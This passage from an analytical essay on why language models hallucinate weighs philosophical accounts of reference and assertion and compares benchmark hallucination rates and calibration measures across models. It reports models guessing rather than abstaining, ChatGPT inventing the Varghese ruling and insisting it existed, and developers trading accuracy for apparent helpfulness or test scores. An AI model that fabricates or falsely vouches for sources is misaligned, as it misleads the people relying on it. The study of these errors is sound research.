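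Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald offer a position between the two. They suggest that a model's output may derive its meaning from its training text, just as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson meant although the photocopier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copy keeps its meaning only if the copying preserves the text. The analogy is therefore weakest for fabrications, where the model has no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald do not say that models are photocopiers, and they think it matters that training makes models sensitive to whether text is intelligible, but an intelligible sentence can still be false.

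The reply about ersatz meaning saves the deflationist from contradiction. But if readers supply the meaning of false outputs, they also supply the meaning of true ones, so "Canberra was founded in 1913" is just as meaningless in itself as "Canberra was founded in 1850". Since both outputs lack meaning of their own, that lack cannot explain why one is true and the other false.

A deflationist might answer that missing reference was supposed to explain only why nothing constrains the output to be true, which is close to what Bender meant by "by chance", and not why individual errors occur. But the number of errors and where they occur depend on other causes, such as how often a fact appears in the training text and whether post-training rewards guessing. Those causes would work the same way if the model's words did refer.

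### Three outputs

The simplest case is a wrong date for a real person, such as a model writing that Peano was born in 1868 instead of 1858. An externalist will say that the name refers to Peano and the model has the year wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye will say that the reader takes the name to refer to Peano. On either account, the name works the same way in the false sentence as it would in the true one. To explain the error, we have to ask why the model gave "1868" a higher probability than "1858", or why the software drew the less probable year.

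An invented citation is more promising for the deflationist, because it does fail to refer. Philosophers call a name without a bearer an empty name. A standard example is "Vulcan", the name of a nonexistent planet that the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed in the nineteenth century to explain Mercury's motion. The title of an invented paper is similar, because nobody ever gave that title to a paper, so an externalist has no history to trace back to one.

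Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence is false when it contains a phrase that refers to nothing. Suppose a model reports that "the 1911 paper by Peano on ordinal ethics" has forty pages, and there is no such paper. Bertrand Russell would count the report as false because it claims, among other things, that the paper exists. P. F. Strawson held that the question of truth does not arise in such cases. On his view, the statement about the page count is not strictly false, although a separate statement that the paper exists would be.

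The name of a fabricated paper refers to nothing because the model invented the paper. The deflationary argument requires the reverse, that the model invents papers because its words do not refer. But if none of its words referred, its citations of real papers would not refer either, and the invented citation would be no different from them in this respect. A student who makes up a source also produces a name that refers to nothing, even though the student's vocabulary does refer.

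Invented citations also usually contain parts that refer to real things. ChatGPT made up the Varghese ruling mostly from parts like these. The judges on its panel exist, and its docket number belongs to a different case. An externalist could say that the number does refer, but to the wrong case.

A true answer reached by luck has the opposite combination. A model may sometimes give the target of sotorasib correctly as KRAS G12C and sometimes give it as KRAS G12D. Both are real mutations, so the words of the true answer refer as well as those of the false one. But a user has no good reason to rely on the true answer, because the process that generated it would have produced G12D almost as readily. Epistemologists similarly hold that a person's lucky guess is not knowledge, even when the person understands every word of it.

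### Other places to look for the fault

Poibeau (2026), in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, concludes that models may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable propositions. He turns from reference to assertion, following the philosopher Robert Brandom. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains Brandom's idea that to assert something is to undertake a commitment, and to understand an assertion is to keep track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to make it. The paper argues that a model's outputs enter into this practice, but that the model itself does not track anyone's commitments.

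The Avianca case illustrates this difference. ChatGPT had nothing to lose when it replied that Varghese "does indeed exist", but Schwartz had to answer to a judge for relying on it. Accountability matters for how far people should trust a model, but it explains less about why a given statement is false. A railway timetable makes no commitments either, and it can be very accurate if the people who compile it check their work.

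Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, puts the emphasis on evidence. In his notation, $R$ maps each sentence $\ell$ to the state of the world that it describes, and $V_0$ gives a state the value 1 if it actually obtains and 0 if it does not. A sentence is true when $V_0[R(\ell)] = 1$. A language model, however, outputs

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_x \hat{f}(x \mid C, P),$$

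which is the most probable string $x$ given the training text $C$ and the prompt $P$. Neither $R$ nor $V_0$ appears in the formula. Now take two possible worlds with the same training text and the same prompt, and suppose that $\hat{y}$ describes something that obtains in one of them and not in the other. The model outputs the same string in both, so in one of the two worlds its output is false. Bouyamourn concludes that being the most probable string does not guarantee being true.

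The proof is sound but limited. It applies equally to a historian, who would write the same book in two different worlds if both had left her the same archives. It also doesn't establish how often models err, because in practice the training text depends on the world. In Bouyamourn's example, a model may output that Donald Trump won the 2020 election. But if Trump had won, newspapers would have printed different articles, and a model trained on them would have learned different probabilities.

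He more usefully explains that a model trained only on true sentences can still produce a false one because a new sentence may resemble a true one without meaning the same thing. Suppose the training text gives the correct birth years of Peano, 1858, and Gödel, 1906. The sentence "Peano was born in 1906" resembles both originals but follows from neither. *Language Without Propositions* argues that grounding would not prevent such combinations, even if every word were securely linked to the thing it stands for. I think this is the most damaging objection to the idea that grounding words would cure fabrication.

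Bouyamourn's remedy is a condition he calls evidential closure, under which a model may output only sentences that mean the same as claims for which it has evidence. In a procedure he names Learn-Babble-Prune, the model generates a candidate sentence, and the system compares it with a store of evidence and discards it if it doesn't paraphrase anything there. The evidence can be text, so a model without senses could meet the condition, provided that somebody has validated the text. Applied literally, the rule would discard even "Peano was older than Gödel", which follows from the two birth years together but paraphrases neither. If the store contains a mistake, the model can repeat it and still satisfy the condition.

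*Language Without Propositions* argues that models lack propositions, and cites as support an experiment in which researchers changed a single stored fact. The model had named Namibia as the capital of Namibia. After researchers corrected this to Windhoek, the model became less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. This is good evidence that the model stored the two facts in an overlapping form, but weaker evidence that it had nothing like a proposition, since damage to one memory can spread to another even if both are memories of facts. The paper proposes building simple propositions into the basic layer of vectors, which it considers necessary but not sufficient for avoiding hallucination.

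In their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense and distinguish two kinds. Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, while hard bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the system is designed to produce human-like text. Whether it is also hard bullshit depends on whether ChatGPT has intentions. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model was trying to represent the world and misperceived it.

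The thesis that language models are indifferent to truth does not require that their words lack reference, and it fits badly with that claim. A politician who does not care whether his unemployment figures are right is still talking about unemployment. If his words referred to nothing, he would be babbling, which is a different fault. Post-training also complicates the charge of indifference, because to the extent that developers reward accurate answers, accuracy has shaped the model, even if the model does not care about anything. Experiments on the model's internal states are needed to find out whether this training leaves it with states that distinguish true statements from false ones.

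### Models that take in images

If models fabricate because they lack contact with things, then vision-language models, which learn from pictures as well as text, should fabricate less, at least about the images they are given. Asking them what an image shows is a fair test because the evidence is in the input. A model does not need to remember an obscure fact to report whether there is a fork on the table.

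Yifan Li and colleagues published a simple test of this kind in 2023. They asked models whether a named object was in a photograph, and the right answer was "no" half the time. They picked some of the absent objects at random, some because they were common across the photographs, and some because they often appear alongside objects in the photograph. Several models answered "yes" to nearly everything, so they were right about half the time. Models were also especially prone to report absent objects that usually accompany the visible ones, as a fork accompanies a plate. Rates from 2023 are a poor guide to current systems, but the pattern of errors looks like the blending that Pinker described in text.

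In 2025, An Vo and colleagues found a similar bias towards the familiar in stronger models. They altered pictures of well-known things, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked models to count. Counting accuracy averaged about 17%, and the models tended to give the usual number. Miscounting stripes is less serious than inventing an object, but it is still a false statement about something in the input.

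These results count against the simple view that sensory input stops fabrication. They do not show that sensory input makes no difference, because that would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without images. They also do not refute the view that models fabricate because their words do not refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, since a model that receives pixels may represent only patterns among pixels. A deflationist can therefore say that the words of vision-language models do not refer either, and that this is why they fabricate. But the deflationist then has to explain what, if not images, would supply reference and why a model that has it should fabricate less.

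One of Coelho Mollo and Millière's thought experiments suggests that even complete sensory data might not be enough to prevent fabrication. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do over their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such a recording. Given the start of somebody's morning, it could generate a continuation that nobody could distinguish from a real recording. They use the example to examine what grounding requires, but it also bears on fabrication, because the network would be generating sights and sounds that nobody had experienced.

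Models that control robots may offer a better test. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on images, language and records of a robot's movements. They argue that some internal states in such systems survive training because they help the robot act successfully. If deflationists are right that models fabricate because they lack contact with the world, a model that has learned to pick up forks should be less likely to report a fork that isn't there. Even if it were, researchers would have to separate the effect of contact from the effect of penalising mistakes, which developers can also do with text alone.

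## How hallucination rates have changed

The trend claim, that scale and training will not greatly lower the rate of hallucination, is hard to settle by measurement because researchers use different denominators to calculate the rate. The same answers can show a steep fall on one definition and a modest fall on another.

### Three rates from the same answers

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compared two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%.

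Let $c$, $w$ and $a$ be the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that $c + w + a = 1$. Errors per question are $w$. Errors per attempt are $w/(c+w)$, which excludes the questions the model declined. A third measure, $w/(w+a)$, is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. It can be called the guessing rate, although some of the wrong answers may be confident mistakes rather than guesses.

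| Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per question | 75% | 26% | 65% |
| Errors per attempt | 76% | 54% | 28% |
| Guessing rate | 99% | 33% | 66% |

By the first measure, the newer model makes about a third as many errors. But when it gives an answer instead of refusing, that answer still contains something false slightly more than half the time.

Because $w + a = 1 - c$, errors per question are the product of two things:

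$$w = (1-c) \times \frac{w}{w+a}.$$

A model's error rate is the share of questions it fails to answer correctly, multiplied by the share of those on which it guesses instead of abstaining. A model can make fewer errors by getting more answers right or by guessing less. The error rate is 0.76 × 0.99, or about 0.75, for o4-mini and 0.78 × 0.33, or about 0.26, for GPT-5-thinking-mini. The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly, so the whole improvement came from abstaining more often.

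Compared with o4-mini, GPT-5-thinking-mini seems to have avoided many wrong answers while giving up very few right ones. It attempted 48% of the questions, and got 22% of all the questions right and 26% wrong. If o4-mini had skipped questions at random until it attempted the same share, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong. The comparison is rough, since the two models may know different things, but it suggests that the newer model did not skip questions at random, which counts against the indifference claim.

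### From TruthfulQA to GPT-5

Early results seemed to support the trend claim. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people might answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. They attributed this to larger models being better at imitating their training text, including its misconceptions.

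Two choices in the test's design limit this finding. Lin and her colleagues selected many of the questions because a large version of GPT-3 got them wrong. They also counted noncommittal replies as truthful, so a small model could score well by avoiding definite answers. Their result still shows that making a model larger will not by itself correct errors that are common in the training text.

In late 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that smaller models answered fewer questions correctly, as one would expect if they store fewer facts. It also reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, early reasoning models, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that they might be using their reasoning to recognise when they did not know. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, almost never declined, which suggests that reasoning does not reliably have this effect.

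The change was also visible on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of facts about public figures. According to the company's April 2025 system card, o1 hallucinated on 16% of the questions, the newer o3 on 33% and o4-mini on 48%. o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59% against 47%, and OpenAI explained that it made more claims overall, both right and wrong. Journalists took the higher hallucination rates as a sign that hallucination was getting worse as models got better at reasoning. If the figures are shares of all the questions, o1 didn't definitely answer about 37% of them and o3 only 8%, and the guessing rate rose from 30% to 80%.

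An independent ranking by the University of Hong Kong showed a similar dip, followed by a recovery. Models were scored on how well they avoided factual hallucination, with higher scores better. GPT-4o scored 53, o3 49 and o4-mini 44, but GPT-5 scored 72 in its thinking mode. OpenAI had reported in GPT-5's system card that GPT-5-thinking made 65% fewer factual errors per claim than o3 on prompts typical of ChatGPT's users, with web browsing on. However, OpenAI was measuring its own product, and browsing may explain part of the reduction.

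### A harder test with longer answers

Tests that were once difficult can become too easy to show further progress. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of only about 1% on LongFact, even without web search. LongFact asks for long answers on well-documented topics. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so GPT-5's score of 95.1% with search is close to the highest possible.

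Their own test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model generates a follow-up question from the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns. Except in coding, the model has to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge then picks out individual claims, searches for the cited source and reads it in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist as described or does not support what the model attributes to it.

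In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". It cited the right paper, but the paper says that the answers should not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught the mistake.

For coding, the judge checks whole responses and flags any that install, import or call something that doesn't exist, such as a function missing from the named library. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the 250 questions in each of the other domains and checked up to five claims per response. They also compared the judge with two postgraduates on about 120 claims. It matched their agreed verdicts 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Because the judge differed from the postgraduates on support about one time in eight, a gap of a few points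 between two models means little.

The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. These rates are much higher than most users would encounter, because the questions are specialised and the model has to document everything it says. A true statement with the wrong source also counts as a hallucination here, as it would for a researcher on summarisation, so these are not rates of falsehood.

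Larger models hallucinated less within each family. Without search, the average rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. Among Anthropic's models, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. Lin and her colleagues had found in 2021 that larger models did worse. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, however, because companies may also train the models in a family differently. Newer models also did better, with GPT-5.2 at 58.8%.

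Letting a model reason before it answers reduced hallucination in some model families. In the legal domain, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning off, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at around 45% at every effort level, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its ordinary one.

GPT-5.2's improvement is particularly informative because the model made more claims and got a smaller share of them wrong, so abstention can't explain its greater reliability. With reasoning off, its legal answers yielded 1,267 claims to check and cited 647 different sources. At high effort, they yielded 1,477 claims and cited 920 sources. HalluHard's rate for these domains is a form of errors per attempt, so declining a question lowers the rate only if the model would have answered that question worse than the rest.

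In conversations about law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate tended to rise with each turn. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier mistakes. Something similar may have happened to Schwartz, who asked ChatGPT more questions after it had supplied the invented ruling. In coding, the rate fell over the three turns, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower and left less room for invention.

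### What search changes

Web search made the largest difference on HalluHard, but not in every domain. The table gives hallucination rates in per cent for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without it.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
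| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search cut Claude's hallucination rate by about two thirds in research and medicine, but its rate in coding went up slightly. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking hallucinated much less in coding but no less in law.

In the research domain, Fan and colleagues also separated invented or misdescribed sources from unsupported content. Search reduced the share of claims with a bad source from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share of claims whose content the source did not support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because the models could not open many of the PDFs they found. A search result usually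 gives a paper's title and perhaps its abstract, which is enough to cite the paper properly but not to report its details. Claude may have had less unsupported content because it cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2-thinking more often cited research papers.

This partly fits Ackermann and Emanuilov's prediction that retrieval only filters errors, which then resurface elsewhere. With search, a mistake is more likely to come with a genuine citation, which makes it harder for a reader to find. But unsupported content also became less common, so the errors did not simply move from the references to the details.

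Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had a similar problem. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test the company Oumi ran for the New York Times on 4,326 searches with SimpleQA questions. In October, Google used Gemini 2 for the summaries, and 85% were correct. By February it had moved to Gemini 3, and 91% were correct. Over the same months, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

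Google's system gave some of the wrong answers even though it had found a relevant page. When asked about Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it found the site that lists him as a member but answered that there was no record of his induction. When asked which river is west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found a suitable tourism site but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. Vision-language models make a similar error when they miscount the stripes on a logo in an image they have been given.

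Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. Its questions are also harder than average, because OpenAI kept only those that at least one model had got wrong. Oumi checked the answers with an AI system, which can also make mistakes. The 91% figure still has some use, but it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary search produces a false summary.

### Invented items and half-known ones

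High hallucination rates on HalluHard could mean that models make things up when they know nothing, or that they know a little and fill in the rest. To find out which, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and papers that do not exist, and others used the same wording for real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The rest were about very obscure or invented facts in geography, history and science.

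Models were more likely to decline to answer when the artwork or paper was invented, and more likely to give a false answer when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has left no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure real one has left enough to make the question look answerable but not enough to supply the answer. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* calls this a "dangerous middle zone", where models fill in missing details with the most likely ones.

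This pattern rules out a crude version of deflationism, on which a model answers every question in the same way and is right only when the likely words happen to be true. Such a model should make up a summary of an invented paper at least as often as of an obscure one. But a deflationist could instead say that the model declines because a title is unfamiliar, without having anything that distinguishes true statements about the title from false ones. Familiarity would also explain the errors about obscure items, which are familiar enough that the model answers. Determining whether the model relies on familiarity or on something closer to truth requires looking inside it.

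It is also easier for a model to decline a question about something someone else made up than to avoid making things up itself. On the short test, GPT-5.2-thinking declined more often than GPT-5.2 without thinking, especially on obscure items. Yet in HalluHard's research conversations, more than a quarter of its claims had a bad source when it worked without search. Schwartz's first requests posed the harder task, because a model can answer a request for supporting cases with text that merely has the right form.

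So far, Bender seems to have been right that better models would make their errors on obscure topics. Her prediction also fits the inflationist comparison of models to students, who usually make exam mistakes on the parts of a subject they half remember.

### How widely capable models differ

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to separate knowledge from guessing. Published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, it has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without tools. The main score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and does not change for an abstention. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that scores zero is wrong as often as it is right.

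Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and unattempted questions. This is the same as the guessing rate in the SimpleQA comparison, except for how it treats partial answers. It can differ greatly from the share of all answers that are false. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in November 2025 while answering 53% of the questions correctly. It therefore answered about 41% of all the questions incorrectly (88% of the remaining 47%).

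Google's own figure is very different. Sims reports in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that, in the company's internal tests, Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time without search. Both figures could be right, since the questions differ and the denominators may as well.

Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when it launched the test, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead because its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than that of xAI's Grok 4, the most accurate model until then. But Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64%, so it gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions, slightly fewer than Gemini 3 Pro. A user who could not tell right answers from wrong ones would therefore have been misled about as often by either model.

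Gemini 3 Pro also had the same hallucination rate as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered considerably more questions correctly. Its greater knowledge reduced errors per question but left its tendency to guess unchanged. According to The Decoder, the hallucination rate then fell by 38 percentage points with the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy on the test rises strongly with model size. The hallucination rate evidently depends on something else, since it stayed the same when accuracy rose and then fell sharply in the next version. The obvious candidate is how developers train a model to respond when it is unsure, partly because most benchmarks give points for a lucky guess and none for an abstention.

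In a later edition of the results, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. The best scores on both measures had improved within months of the launch, but different models led on each.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy to separate models, added new ones, and corrected some. It warns against comparing scores directly with the old version. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed. An earlier break in the scores came in August, when the company changed the language model that grades the answers.

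Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the scores so far, even though some of the questions are now public. Across the 86 models that Artificial Analysis tested when it launched the new version, scores on public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

Leading models differ greatly on version 1.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, with 68% of answers correct and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so Fable got about 22% wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable but made less than a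 quarter as many errors.

One reported hallucination rate for Carbon is 4.2%, but Artificial Analysis gives 11%. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released just before Carbon, so the 4.2% figure may come from confusing the two models. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon leads on the net score, which also rewards correct answers, rather than on hallucination rate.

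Argon shows why the distinction matters. Its hallucination rate on this test is only 4%, but it is not among the three models with the highest net scores, all of which scored at least 46. To miss that level with so few hallucinations, it must have answered fewer than about half of the questions correctly and left many unanswered.

Google says that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in its internal tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Carbon has the higher rate on Artificial Analysis' test, but this does not contradict Google's statement, because that test covers short answers from memory, while Google's covers claims in a long piece of work with sources at hand. HalluHard shows that results on these two kinds of task can differ widely. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's documents for the earlier model, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz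 also concludes that its hallucinations are down, but he complains that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead.

### Whether the trend claim holds

The trend claim is about scale and training, so the effect of search is not direct evidence against it. A deflationist can say that a model with a search engine makes fewer errors for the same reason a person with an encyclopedia does. That leaves the evidence from models that answer without search.

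Hallucination rates have fallen most clearly in Google's models. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 41% of the AA-Omniscience questions, or 44% of those it attempted. In autumn 2026, Carbon was wrong on about 5% of the questions in version 1.1, or 7% of those it attempted. The two sets of questions differ, so the size of the fall is approximate. Easier questions are unlikely to explain it, because the newer set leaves out many of the easy questions and most models score lower on it.

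Most of this drop came from models declining to answer more often. The share of questions that Google's best-scoring model did not answer correctly fell only from 47% to about 41%, while its hallucination rate fell from 88% to 11%. If Carbon had guessed as readily as Gemini 3 Pro, it would have given wrong answers to about 36% of the questions instead of 5%.

This drop in the error rate shows that, for short factual questions, the trend claim is false as a statement about what training can do. A model can lower its error rate to any level by answering fewer questions, but Carbon still answered more than half of them correctly, and only about one in fourteen of its attempts was wrong. If Carbon had been unable to tell which questions to decline, declining more of them would have reduced its correct and wrong answers in equal proportion and left its errors per attempt unchanged.

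Hallucination rates fall more slowly when the improvement comes from knowledge alone. On HalluHard, which gives little credit for abstaining, GPT-5.2-thinking had a rate of 53.8% without search, a relative reduction of 17% from the 64.8% of GPT-5-thinking a few months earlier. The largest GPT-5 model had a rate 16% lower than the smallest, and Opus had a rate about a quarter lower than Haiku. In every case, more than half of the claims were still unsupported. These numbers give some support to the trend claim, at least for long answers about specialised material, but they only cover models up to the beginning of 2026.

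Models may have made no recent progress on some tasks. *HalluWorld* (2026) uses small artificial grid worlds, so every claim about them is definitely true or false. On its hardest tasks, o3 hallucinated 15.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 17.8%, although o3 is about a year older than the others. These tasks were chosen because at least five models had hallucinated on them at least 20% of the time, and choosing tasks this way tends to hide progress. Still, knowing more about the real world doesn't help with an invented grid, which may be why the newer models did no better.

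Gains from abstention are also easier to reverse than gains from knowledge. OpenAI's o3 was more accurate than o1 but also hallucinated more. In late 2026, Fable 5.1 still gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on about two thirds of the questions it fails to get right, although Carbon, a model of similar ability, does so less often. Developers have to train for a low hallucination rate, and they may give it up for other goals, such as making a model seem helpful or score well on tests that do not penalise guessing.

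## Whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy

Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience suggest that some signal separated the questions it was likely to get right from the rest. Researchers study such a signal by assigning each answer a confidence between 0 and 1 and checking how often answers with a given confidence are right.

A model is calibrated if the two agree. In the example from *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), 30% of the cases to which a model gives a probability of 0.3 should turn out as predicted. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses as its main metric. Researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence. For each bin $B_m$, they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right:

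$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with the following (invented) results.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.60 | 18 | 0.60 | 0 |
| High | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.12. The model's average confidence (0.69) exceeds its accuracy (0.61) by only 0.08, because its underconfidence in the low bin partly cancels its overconfidence in the high bin. The ECE avoids this cancellation because it averages the absolute values of the gaps.

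A calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of the SimpleQA questions right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 24%, its expected calibration error (ECE) would have been about zero, but three quarters of its answers would have been wrong. Because the confidence was the same for every answer, it would not have helped anyone tell which ones were wrong.

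Confidence can distinguish right answers from wrong ones only if the model tends to give the right ones higher confidence, which is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model in the table scores about 0.62. A model that gave 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one would score 1, however badly calibrated it was.

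The indifference claim is about discrimination rather than calibration. Good calibration is evidence against it only if the model's confidence varies between answers, because then the more confident answers are right more often.

### Four measures of confidence

Researchers can put a number on a model's confidence in several ways. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model whether this is true or false and take the token probability of "True", say 0.75, as the model's confidence. The researcher can also ask how confident the model is and take the percentage it gives as its stated confidence.

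Agreement across repeated samples is another measure of confidence. If the model is asked 100 separate times who directed the film and names Fincher 95 times, its confidence is 95%. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its confidence in Fincher is 40%.

Willingness to answer gives only a yes or a no, but a scoring rule can turn it into a test of confidence. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention none, and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. A model that has probability $p$ of being right gains $p - k(1-p)$ on average by answering, so it should answer only if

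$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

On AA-Omniscience, where the penalty for a wrong answer is one point ($k = 1$), a model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of three points, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%. Santosh Vempala, who studied hallucination with researchers at OpenAI, uses the term "behavioral calibration" for abstaining whenever confidence is below such a threshold.

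The four measures can give conflicting results. ChatGPT's reply to Schwartz that the Varghese case "does indeed exist" had high stated confidence, but the token probabilities behind it may have been much lower, and another run might have produced the opposite answer.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early study, came from Anthropic and mainly tested base models with between 800 million and 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", calibration and accuracy both got worse, because the model chose that option too rarely. A model could do well on the original questions just by comparing the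 options, but to avoid fabrication it needs something closer to the ability to recognise that none of them is right.

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer and then judge whether its own answer was true or false. They took the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this probability tended to stay near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model several of its own attempts first also helped. Models of all sizes were better at judging answers from smaller models.

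Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and gave the model an extra output to predict the share that was correct. If 20 of the 30 were correct, the target was two thirds. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions for the largest model. The problems in the last row were in neither training set.

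| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

What the models learned from training on trivia carried over to other subjects, though only slightly better than chance for story completion. Calibration carried over less well, and the models were mostly underconfident on the new subjects.

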